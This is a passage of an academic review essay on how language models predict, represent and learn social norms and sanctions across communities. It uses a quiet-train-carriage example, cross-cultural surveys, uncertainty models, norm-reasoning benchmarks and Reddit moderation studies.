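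The experiment cannot show whether models understand that sanctioning depends on others' expectations, because the scenarios never varied those expectations. A direct test would describe the same phone call twice, once in a carriage where most passengers think strangers should not intervene, and once in a carriage where most wish someone would speak up. A model that understands this dependence should predict more objections in the second carriage.

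The claim about reference networks is too strong for at least four of the six models. Answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-OSS all shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger. These models took closeness into account but were poorly calibrated, because they still predicted too much intervention overall.

The models also gave different answers about what observers would do and what they should do, so they distinguished the two questions. Their answers about what observers should do matched people's less well, but this doesn't show that they confuse the two kinds of expectation. A rater can answer the "should" question with a personal opinion, so to measure a normative expectation, the researchers would also have had to ask what most people think the observer should do.

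Even the evidence of miscalibration has limits. Each scenario had at least three raters and about six on average, so a few unusual answers could change the majority view of a case. The researchers tested only one form of prompt. They expect rewording to make little difference because the models' answers varied systematically with closeness, but a different prompt could still raise or lower the predicted punishment at every level of closeness. The models' answers also varied less than people's. A model that always gave the most probable reaction would overstate how common that reaction is, even if it ranked the possible reactions correctly.

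The human answers are also predictions, and Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others punish. If these raters did, the models' predictions are even further from what observers actually do. The researchers suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, or that later training may reward decisive answers, but they tested neither explanation.

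The error could also affect the norms themselves. If 100 passengers each ask a chatbot about taking a call, and it tells them all to expect a confrontation, they may come to believe that most passengers support the ban. The chatbot would then have helped create the pluralistic ignorance that keeps the carriage silent.

### Punishing people who fail to punish

Some metanorms require people to react to a violation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) traces the term to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose simulations included penalties for those who let a violation pass. In a carriage with such a metanorm, passengers might scold the caller and then the neighbour who said nothing.

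In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, researchers at the University of Otago tested whether five models could recognise this kind of punishment. The five norms were knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. For each norm, two stories showed someone following it and four showed someone breaking it. Reactions to the breach ranged from none to punishment of both the violator and the bystanders who stayed silent. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and drew a four-panel comic strip for each.

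The models answered eight questions about each story and strip, including what the norm was, whether anyone broke it, and whether anyone punished people for failing to punish. They averaged 95 per cent on the text and 84 per cent on the images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 per cent on the text, or three wrong answers out of 240. The stories in which someone punished the bystanders were the hardest, with a median score of 75 per cent for text and images together, compared with 95.8 per cent for the other stories about breaches.

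Only five stories in each format involved punishing bystanders, so one confusing story or drawing could noticeably affect the result. Two authors set the correct answers, and outside evaluators checked them for only two of the five norms. All five models are older than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Above all, the stories describe the punishment, so a model only has to recognise it. The models are never asked whether the bystanders had a duty to speak up, or whether the person who scolded them had standing to scold them.

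A model can't assume that a group's metanorms support its norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents running on language models developed Axelrod's metanorm, punishing those who failed to punish cheating. When the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and the agents punished anyone who punished a cheat. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw this as disruptive. An observer who knew only that the group had a rule against cheating would have expected the agents to punish the cheats instead.

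## Representing norms that differ between communities

Everyone who judged NormReact's scenarios lived in the United States. In another country, a passenger who takes a call in a quiet carriage might get a different reaction, or none. A model that advises people in many places therefore needs to represent whose norm it is describing, how much that group agrees on it, and how good the evidence is.

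### What varies and what does not

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 22,863 people for *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021). The survey covered ten acts, such as singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated each act, and four responses to it, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The four responses were making an angry remark, gossiping, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing.

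In almost every country, people found sanctions more appropriate when they thought worse of the act. The average within-country correlation between the rating of an act and the rating of a response was −0.77 for an angry remark, −0.67 for gossip, −0.39 for avoidance and 0.57 for doing nothing.

Of the responses, the angry remark was rated highest in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. Among those 31, the most acceptable sanction was gossip in 17 countries and avoidance in Thailand. In countries where physical confrontation was rated higher, avoidance also tended to be rated higher (a correlation of 0.56) and gossip lower (−0.72), although the way the researchers standardised the ratings makes negative correlations somewhat stronger. In richer countries, gossip was more acceptable and physical confrontation less acceptable.

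Each country's preferences for how to respond to a breach were much the same whether someone had taken too much of a shared resource or behaved oddly. A model could therefore learn how people in a country react to one kind of breach and apply it to others there, but it should not assume that people in other countries react the same way. For example, a visitor from a country where people respond with angry remarks might take train passengers' silence about a phone call as approval, even though the passengers complain about it to their families that evening.

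Opinions of the acts themselves vary less. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports ratings of 15 behaviours in ten situations by 25,422 people in 90 societies. People everywhere put the behaviours in a similar order, and the paper calls the variation between societies "relatively small". This helps explain why models' estimates match survey ratings well within a society but capture little of the difference between societies. A single worldwide ranking of behaviours would match the ratings in almost any society fairly well, even with no information specific to that society.

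The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would see as its main problem. The main options were that it is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate or that it makes no sense. The researchers divided the societies in half by how much people value care and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. People in both halves gave very similar reasons, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96.

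Societies differ more in how much weight they give each objection to a behaviour than in which objections they recognise. Those that put care and liberty first tend to have looser norms overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter norms about behaviour that is inconsiderate in a particular situation, such as taking a phone call in a quiet train carriage. A developer could therefore save a lot of work by recording once what people object to in each behaviour, then estimating only a few weights for each society. This method would miss arbitrary local customs, such as which hand to eat with, because they can't be derived from any set of weights.

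### What counts as a community

Bicchieri defines a norm as existing in a population but doesn't specify how to choose the population. For representing norms, a community is a group whose members look mainly to one another when deciding whether to follow a particular norm. A person therefore belongs to different communities for different norms. A doctor on a train looks to the other passengers when deciding whether to make a phone call, to other doctors when deciding whether to discuss a patient, to members of her religion when deciding what to eat, and to other users of a forum when deciding how bluntly to post there. How she queues for the train may depend on her country.

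These memberships overlap. If the hospital rings while the doctor is on the train, her colleagues expect her to answer and the passengers expect quiet. A model has to work out what each group expects of the call, rather than decide which group she really belongs to. Her colleagues care whether she answers, and the passengers care where she stands and how loudly she talks, so she can probably satisfy both by talking quietly at the end of the carriage.

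People who belong to more than one group can also have norms specific to that combination. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected descriptions of cultural practices from TikTok and Reddit and put no limit on what could count as a cultural group. It includes entries for Californians, Asian Americans and international students. It describes Italian Americans as having varying ties to their Italian heritage, and averaging the norms of Italy and the United States would not produce theirs.

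Most researchers use nationality instead, largely because surveys and reference works are organised by country. This has some justification, since Eriksson and colleagues found that metanorms differed much more between countries than between cities in the same country, or between students and other people there. But they sampled only cities with universities, so, as they acknowledge, they could not detect differences between town and countryside or between social classes.

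A model that applies a country's majority view to everyone can misjudge most members of a minority. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's people belong to a majority in which 90 per cent object to phone calls on trains, and the rest belong to a minority in which only 10 per cent object. Nationally, 74 per cent object. A model that always answers "people there object" therefore agrees with 74 per cent of the population, but with 90 per cent of the majority and only 10 per cent of the minority. A more accurate national figure would not make the model's answer any more accurate for the minority.

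### Three things that one probability hides

Suppose a model estimates a 50 per cent chance that a passenger will accept a short call. There are at least three possible reasons for this figure:

- Communities differ. In one, 90 per cent accept short calls, and in another of equal size, 10 per cent do. Pooling them gives (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.
- One community is divided, and half its members accept short calls.
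- The model has no idea what share accepts them, so it answers 50 per cent.

In the first case, the model should ask which community the user means. In the second, it should warn that about half the passengers will mind. In the third, it should say that it doesn't know, or look for evidence.

A beta distribution can separate the second case from the third because it describes how probable each possible share is. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*), and for a given mean its spread shrinks as *a* + *b* grows. Beta(1, 1) treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Beta(50, 50) has the same mean, so the mean alone can't distinguish the two, but its standard deviation is about 0.05, which makes a share between 40 and 60 per cent very likely.

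All three sources of uncertainty can be put on one scale. Pick a passenger at random and score their answer 1 if they accept the call and 0 if they don't. If the average chance of acceptance is *m*, the variance of the answer is *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 when *m* is 0.5. If *p* is the share of a group that accepts calls, this variance is the sum of three parts:

- disagreement within groups, which is the expected value of *p*(1 − *p*);
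- variation between groups, which is the variance of the groups' average estimates of *p*;
- the model's ignorance, which is the average variance of its estimate of *p* for each group.

| What the model believes | Within groups | Between groups | Ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal communities, at exactly 90% and 10% | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One community, at exactly 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
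| One community, Beta(50, 50) | 0.248 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| One community, Beta(1, 1) | 0.167 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

More data about the same groups would reduce only the model's ignorance of their norms. Learning which community the user means would remove the uncertainty caused by variation between groups. Neither would remove the real disagreement among members of a group.

### The Dirichlet-multinomial layer

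The softmax layer that usually ends a verdict model can't express differences between communities. Lourie and colleagues point out that an output of 0.5 could mean either a 50 per cent chance that everyone picks a given answer or certainty that half of them will. For Scruples, they tried a replacement layer that separates disagreement among people from uncertainty in the prediction.

Like an ordinary model, this one computes a score *z* for each possible verdict. The new layer exponentiates the scores, as softmax does, but doesn't divide the results by their sum. It uses these values, α = *e*^*z*, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two answers. Each α divided by the sum of all the α values gives the expected vote share for that verdict, which equals its softmax probability. The sum itself measures the model's confidence in those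 shares.

With two verdicts, scores of 0 and 0 give Beta(1, 1), and scores of 3.91 and 3.91 give roughly Beta(50, 50). Softmax would turn both pairs into 0.5 and 0.5, losing the difference.

The model learns how confident to be from the vote counts, because training raises the probability it assigns to the votes people actually cast. If ten people vote and split five to five, Beta(50, 50) gives that count a probability of 0.23, and Beta(1, 1) gives it 0.09. If all ten choose the same answer, Beta(1, 1) still gives that count 0.09, but Beta(50, 50) gives it only 0.0015. A model that confidently predicts an even split therefore gains a little when it is right and loses much more when it is wrong, so it should learn to keep its α values small for stories it can't judge.

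On the Scruples anecdotes, the new layer lowered RoBERTa's cross-entropy from 1.046 to 1.030, compared with an estimated best possible score of 0.742. Cross-entropy is higher when a model gives low probability to the votes people cast. Much of the small improvement probably came from using all the votes, because the ordinary model had trained only on the most popular verdict for each story. When Lourie and colleagues trained a softmax model on the full vote shares, it and the new layer both scored 1.027 on the development data. The layer gives more information about the model's uncertainty, but this experiment did not show that it predicts votes better than a softmax trained on the full vote shares.

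The model also cannot represent variation between groups, because all the votes came from one forum, with no record of which voters belonged to which community. Suppose some posts attract voters only from the community that accepts calls at 90 per cent, others only from the community at 10 per cent, and nothing in the text shows which. The beta distribution with the right mean and variance is about Beta(0.28, 0.28), which is even wider than Beta(1, 1). This prediction would look like ignorance of both communities, even if the model had learned both rates perfectly. If every post attracted an equal mixture of the two, the prediction would instead look like a confident estimate that a single community was divided.

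A developer could fix this by adding the community to the model's input, so that the model produces a separate distribution for each group. That requires votes labelled by community. The model's confidence would also apply only to communities like those in its training data. For example, a narrow distribution learned from Reddit is not evidence of how accurately the model would predict a monastery's norms.

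### Who speaks for a community

The people who label data about a community's norms are often outsiders to it. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on etiquette from 75 countries, using norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with members of each community. The crowd workers who checked a sample of the stories came from the United States, Mexico and India. Such workers can tell whether a story fits a written rule, but usually not whether people in Egypt or South Korea follow it. When Shi and colleagues had people compare two models' answers, the judges struggled to say which was more culturally aware, partly because they didn't belong to the groups in question.

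Surveys reach only some insiders. Students made up 79 per cent of the participants in the 57-country study, and the average age in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* was 27. To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers in that second study left out questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so data are missing in places where these norms may well be unusually strict.

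Online posts cover far more topics than a survey can. For the TikTok part of *CultureBank*, Shi and colleagues started with 720,000 English comments on posts with the hashtags "culturaldifference" and "cultureshock". They used one program to pick out the comments about culture and a language model to extract details such as the group, the setting and the behaviour. They then clustered similar descriptions, dropped clusters with fewer than five, and used another model to summarise each remaining cluster, which produced about 12,000 entries.

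Many people who write under "cultureshock" are presumably visitors or migrants. One entry records that electricity bills and driving habits surprise Americans in France. This shows what Americans notice rather than what the French expect of one another. Norms that surprise nobody are likely to be missing from the collection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling is biased and recommend that future collections record whose perspective each description reflects.

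CultureBank preserves some dissent. For example, it records that some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to work out prices and taxes separately, while others are not. Each entry gives the number of comments behind it and an agreement level, which is the share of those comments that agree with the practice described. Both numbers are necessary because an agreement level based on fewer comments is less certain. Three agreeing comments out of five and 30 out of 50 both give a level of 0.6, but if every share was equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.17 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

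The level of agreement with a norm doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose 80 per cent of a village supports early marriage. The other 20 per cent could be scattered across all its families or could be most of the unmarried daughters, who may form a separate community on this question. A model that recorded only the 80 per cent figure would lose the daughters' view.

People who reject a norm can also describe it accurately. For example, a daughter may know exactly what her father's friends expect, even if she disagrees with them. A survey should therefore report, separately for each subgroup, both members' own opinions and what they think others expect. Whether people should follow a norm that some members reject is a separate question.

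### Norms that change

A model's training text comes from different decades as well as different communities. If 20 per cent of people accepted a behaviour in 2003 and 80 per cent accept it now, equal amounts of text from both periods could suggest that the community is evenly divided, which is true of neither period.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings of 12 behaviours in 22 societies with ratings from about 20 years earlier. The table shows some of the changes on a six-point scale.

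| Behaviour | Average change | Societies where ratings rose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 40.9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2 |

Norms became more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. A model that assumed norms loosen with time would therefore be wrong about flirting and arguing almost everywhere. This may be one reason most of the models tested in 2026 did no better than chance at estimating the direction of change.

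Even the largest of these shifts averaged less than 0.03 points a year, so a survey a few years old should still be a good guide to norms about familiar behaviour. Norms about new technology may change faster, but only the recent survey covered mobile phone use, so the comparison gives no trend for the behaviour at issue in the carriage.

Developers can at least date their records, as CultureBank does by storing the period its comments come from. NormAd treats each country's etiquette as fixed, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss changes and reinforce stereotypes.

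### Local detail and stereotypes

A norm and a stereotype can be worded similarly. "Passengers in this country expect quiet" describes expectations that someone could check by asking, while "People from this country are quiet" attributes a trait to individuals because of where they come from. A model that stores both as facts about a country may treat the norm as a personal trait and tell a user from that country that they must prefer silence.

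*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a model more cultural information makes it stereotype more. Each of the roughly 4,600 questions describes a person with one stereotypical trait, such as being a fighter, and asks which of four nationalities the person has. The right answer is always that one can't tell. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with no outside information. When it could use text from a web search, it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

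The test shows that a model can treat a retrieved generalisation as evidence about a person. It doesn't show that searching is harmful when a user asks about etiquette, because it penalises inferences from a trait to a nationality. Leaving out local detail would avoid that danger but make the model much less useful, because "be considerate" doesn't help a passenger who wants to know whether to answer the phone. A better safeguard is to use information about a community only to predict what the people around the user expect, and to let users say what they prefer themselves.

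### Naming the community in the prompt

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model which community is involved. *NormAd* measures how much this helps compared with giving the model more specific information. It contains 2,633 short stories that don't mention where they take place. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral, and gets one of three kinds of context:

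- the country: Egypt;
- the country and a value: respect and appreciation for the host's effort;
- the rule: leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation and signify abundance.

The correct answer is no. The value alone doesn't determine this answer, because an empty plate can also express appreciation. A guest who doesn't know the custom could reason carefully from the value and still reach the wrong conclusion.

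| Context | Accuracy of the best models (%) | Accuracy of people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56 | not tested |
| Country and value | 59–63 | 91.6 |
| Rule | 81.8 (Mistral 7B), 87.6 (GPT-4) | 95.6 |

Adding the value helped a little and giving the rule helped a lot, so these models mainly lacked knowledge of the norms. Once they had the rule, they mostly had to check whether the story fit it, but they still struggled when the rule was irrelevant to the story and the correct answer was neutral. In those cases, five of the better models averaged only 42 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for people. In a carriage version of the test, they would often have used a rule about phone calls to judge someone eating a sandwich.

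The comparison with people is rough. The 91.6 per cent figure comes from only 36 stories about India, China and South Korea, judged by graduate students from those countries. The figure for the rule comes from two graduate students. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it had helped write and filter the stories. The Cultural Atlas describes only the dominant culture of each country, so a model could lose marks for correctly describing a minority's customs.

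All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's. But even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were poor at telling which societies are more accepting of a given behaviour, so naming a country still doesn't reliably elicit knowledge of its norms. Naming a smaller community may well help even less, because there is less text about it.

### Retrieving local norms

If the model lacks the rule, a program can look it up. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first method combined CultureBank with three other collections, searched them using a query based on the user's question, and added the closest entries to the prompt. In a more selective version, the model first discarded entries it classified as irrelevant. The second method used a commercial service that searched the web and added text from the pages it found. They tested the collections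 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, but web search only with Gemini.

Web search helped Gemini with facts. On questions about everyday life in Ethiopia, it raised accuracy from 60.3 to 74.2 per cent, while the best version using the collections reached 62.9 per cent. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, Gemini without help chose Real Madrid over "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Web search also gave Gemini its best results on NormAd, both when it was given only the country and when it was also given the value.

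The collections were less reliable. GPT-4o mini did best on NormAd with selective retrieval when the prompt named only the country, but with no retrieval when the prompt also included the value. Some entries matched only the country or only the situation, and these misled the models. Coverage was also uneven, with about a quarter of CultureBank's entries describing the United States.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had Gemini write short stories set in ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither kind of retrieval made a significant difference to the ratings, even though retrieval had improved answers to factual questions. With web search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings, so part of this result reflects a failure to follow instructions. The researchers distinguish knowing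 facts about a culture from writing like someone who has lived in it, and they found that retrieval helped mainly with the first.

The experiments used only small models and English prompts, so larger models might make better use of what they retrieve. But no search will find a norm that nobody has written down. This is a serious limit for small communities, especially one as small as the passengers in a single train carriage.

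### Training models for particular communities

Another option is to fine-tune a model on a community's own norms. In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) asked whether a model trained mostly on majority views could learn opposing ones this way. No suitable data from real subgroups existed, so they reversed the norms in the Moral Stories dataset instead.

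In deontic logic, a norm can have two kinds of opposite. If calls are forbidden, denying the norm means that calls are permitted, and a permitted call may be optional or required. Kiehne and colleagues therefore built two datasets. In one, they made each norm optional, so that both following and breaking the original were acceptable. In the other, they reversed each norm, so that the acceptable and unacceptable actions changed places. They report that models can reach high accuracy on such norms when fine-tuned on suitable data.

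This is good evidence that fine-tuning can overcome what a model has learned about the majority, but real communities seldom differ from the majority so completely. Vegetarians, for example, reject the majority's norms about meat but share most of its other norms. Some of the reversed norms were also nonsense, such as "It is ambitious to ignore someone after a one-night stand", which scored 0 out of 3 for correctness.

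Shi and colleagues instead trained two models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, each on entries from CultureBank's many groups at once. People compared answers from the most heavily trained version of Mixtral with answers from the original. They judged the trained version more culturally aware 36 per cent of the time and equally good 49 per cent of the time. On another test, which involves predicting how Americans and Indians would interpret the same sentences, that version's F1 score fell from 59.9 to 56.3 for the United States and from 60.8 to 55.4 for India. A version of Mixtral with simpler training improved slightly on both. Training on one collection can therefore make a model worse at handling cultural differences that the collection doesn't cover.

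Using a separate model for each community would also require a way to handle people who belong to several. Ten possible memberships give 1,024 combinations, and each model would need retraining as norms changed. Written norms are easier to combine and update. In 2026, NormCraft, which supplies written norms to an unmodified model, covered cultural norms better than fine-tuning the same model did.

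### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with conflicting values, instead of fitting it to one average set of preferences. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of it in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, follow the values of a group the user specifies, or give each answer as often as the population would. In Modular Pluralism, a design that Rao and colleagues mention, several language models collaborate, so different models could represent different communities.

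The three kinds of model would give different advice about the two communities that accept calls at rates of 90 and 10 per cent. The first would explain that short calls are fine on some trains and unwelcome on others. The second would ask which train the user is on before answering. The third, matched to the whole population, would approve of the call half the time. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but a passenger asking for advice would get an effectively random answer, even though each community has a fairly clear norm.

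Presenting a range of views works better for a single divided community, provided the model's answer includes how many people hold each view. Otherwise a view held by 2 per cent would seem as common as one held by half.

Recent results suggest that current models would do poorly on two of these forms. A model can follow a specified group only if it has learned how that group differs from others, and the models tested in 2026 had learned little about how societies differ. To match a population, a model's answers must vary as much as people's do, but the answers of the models tested on NormReact varied less. Models trained for pluralism might do better, but neither experiment tested them.

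Rao and colleagues suggest letting users state their own norms or opt out of cultural adaptation. This avoids guessing someone's values from their nationality, and their results support it, since the models did best when given the explicit rule. But the people who most need advice are often newcomers, who can't state the rule because they don't know it yet, though they can watch how the people around them behave.

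## Learning an unfamiliar community's norms from its behaviour

A passenger on an unfamiliar train can learn some of its norms by watching what people do and how others react. If two people glare at a man who answers his phone and nobody glares at a woman eating crisps, calls are probably frowned upon and crisps are probably fine. A language model that joins a forum or acts for a company may have to learn norms the same way.

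### Why stored norms are not enough

There are far too many norms for developers to list. Leibmann and Weld (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 different written rules from 5,225 Reddit communities, about 13 per community, and tracked how the rules changed over more than five years. Communities also have unwritten rules, which this count does not include.

A model could at least store the norms that most communities share. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) identified eight of them from 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 communities. Racist and homophobic slurs, for example, broke the rules almost everywhere. But communities that share a norm can still make opposite decisions. Many removed political comments that went against the local view of Donald Trump, so some removed praise of him while others removed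 criticism.

Norms also change. Everyday etiquette changes slowly across a society, but a small group can change its norms quickly. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites an experiment in which an entire group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25 per cent of the group. New activities also raise new questions. In Patel's *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025), Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, imagines a group that condemns people who sit under a tree while others work. When a former bow maker starts spending his time supervising apprentices, the group has to decide whether he is being lazy.

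Developers could give a model general principles and train it to use its judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that this should, in principle, cope better with new circumstances than fixed rules do. This approach would help with the bow maker, but many norms are arbitrary, and a newcomer can't work out from good judgment alone that a forum expects every message to open with a greeting.

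### Normative competence

Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose building systems that learn such norms as they go. Their research agenda, *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calls this ability normative competence, which means detecting social sanctions, tracing them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting in response.

One of their examples is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A salesperson for one supplier sends emails that insult a racial group. Some communities would expect the retailer to drop the supplier, while others would consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. The retailer can't write instructions for every such case in advance, and the laws and norms it might refer to also have gaps. So when a case like this arises, the agent has to work out what its community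 expects.

The agenda also defines competence formally. A community has a pattern of behaviour *π*\*, a pattern of sanctions *σ*, and a classification *C* of each action in each situation as permissible or not. A newcomer doesn't know these and has to update its beliefs about them from experience. It is *ε*-competent across a range of communities if its performance is within *ε* of that of an agent that knew all three from the start. Even an ideal learner may not reach an *ε* of zero, because the only way to discover some rules is to break them and be sanctioned.

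A competent agent could learn which rules nobody enforces and break them. The agenda therefore distinguishes competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a breach would go unpunished.

### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if a person following it has no direct material effect on anybody else. A dress code is silly in this sense, even though people may care about it deeply, but a ban on phone calls in a quiet carriage is not, because it lets other passengers sleep.

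The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke them over a grill, which seems to do nothing for the arrow's flight. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would not smoke the feathers. But other villagers mock one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, which suggests that these practices are norms.

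Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people see whether their group enforces its rules. In their model, some members of a group are punishers, who always act against violations they witness, and the rest never do. Nobody knows the share of punishers, *θ*, and anyone may leave the group. When someone might break an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. The expected payoff is *θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1, so, ignoring the cost of enforcement, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

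When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything but still learns whether the bystander would enforce it. Suppose 70 per cent of members are punishers, and someone sees two tests of important rules in a month. Their estimate of *θ* has a standard error of about 0.32, so they could easily conclude that punishers are a minority. Seeing 18 tests of silly rules as well would reduce the standard error to about 0.10.

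The researchers simulated groups of 100 members. When enforcement took few points, groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive when members wrongly believed that punishers had become rare. They also broke up faster when punishers really had become too rare for membership to be worthwhile. When enforcement took more points, 0.02 per interaction, the groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while those with few kept their members. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended this work to agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them learn to enforce and obey rules reliably.

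The argument holds only if people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. That may often be true, but a passenger who tuts at someone's shoes on a seat might still ignore a theft. In practice, a newcomer can't dismiss a behaviour as irrelevant just because it seems pointless.

### Learning norms by completing patterns

Hadfield and her coauthors model people as pursuing their own goals and avoiding punishment. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Joel Leibo and colleagues explain norm learning without appealing to goals or rewards. In their account, people predict what someone like them would do in a situation like this one, and then do it.

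In one of their examples, Alice likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on a table. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she will probably take the banana this time. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, this will affect what she does whenever apples are around.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words and recall, from implicit norms, which repeated experience has made automatic. They compare explicit norms to a language model's use of examples in its prompt, and implicit norms to changes in its weights. A newcomer would at first rely on a few remembered examples and later follow the norm without recalling them.

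In this theory, bystanders also learn from sanctions, so Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms by observing whom it sanctions.

But in their account, people also follow precedent, copying what they remember others doing. Precedent alone sustains a convention, while a norm also needs a pattern of sanctions. A learner that gave too much weight to precedent and too little to sanctions would therefore adopt a group's conventions along with its norms.

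### Separating a rule from a habit

Suppose the messages on a forum often open with a greeting (feature X) and end with a star (feature Y). A newcomer sees a message with a greeting but no star get a reply, and one with a star but no greeting go unanswered. People sometimes answer a message that breaks the rule or overlook one that follows it, so suppose reactions match the rule 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how probable the two reactions are under four possible rules.

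| Rule | X without Y gets a reply | Y without X is ignored | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is required | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Y is required | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Both are required | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The evidence favours "X is required" over "Y is required" by 81 to 1. If all four rules seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that only the greeting is required is now 81 per cent. This assumes the two reactions were independent. If both reactions depended on one moderator, who was asleep when the second message arrived, the evidence would be weaker.

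Now suppose every accepted message has both a greeting and a star. Such messages satisfy all four rules, so each reply has a probability of 0.9 whichever rule is true. The odds of each rule don't change, even after a thousand messages. To learn more, the newcomer has to wait for someone to leave out one feature, or leave one out of its own message and risk being ignored.

A lack of reaction can also be weak evidence that an act is permitted, because strangers often ignore breaches. Suppose they frown at 30 per cent of forbidden acts and 2 per cent of permitted ones. A frown then favours "forbidden" by 15 to 1, but the absence of a frown favours "permitted" by only 1.4 to 1 (0.98 / 0.70). A newcomer would need to see many phone calls go without a frown before concluding that calls are permitted.

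### Reddit's unwritten rules

Reddit moderators remove comments and users vote on them, which leaves a real record of sanctions. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, three people compared high- and low-scoring replies to 50 posts from five communities and wrote down the norms that seemed to explain the scores.

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) used comment removals from 2016 and 2017 to fine-tune a separate BERT model for each of 97 communities, to predict which comments moderators would remove. These models averaged an F1 score of 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given the community's name and 0.68 when given its written rules.

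The written rules helped in some communities. On a fantasy football forum, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, still far below BERT's 0.82. Kim and colleagues suggest that moderators' actual criteria often go beyond the written rules. The comparison is imperfect because one prompt asked whether moderators would remove a comment and the other asked whether the rules prohibited it.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers trained another version that splits each comment into two parts, scores each part and adds the scores, so it can also score a short phrase by itself. On the fantasy football forum, "should I use" strongly predicted removal, probably because the rules forbid separate threads about a member's own team. A moderator presumably objects to the thread rather than the phrase, but the data didn't include which thread a comment came from.

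Kim and colleagues also tested 60 of these models on 50 chatbot-written comments that mentioned a "mod" (moderator) without criticising one. Sixteen of the models flagged all 50. Those communities may forbid any talk of moderators, since 16 per cent of communities had removed more than 90 per cent of comments containing the word. Or the moderators may object only to criticism, and almost every comment that mentioned them may have been critical. As with the greeting and the star, if the two features nearly always occur together, we can't tell from the record which one the moderators are punishing.

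### A newcomer in a debate

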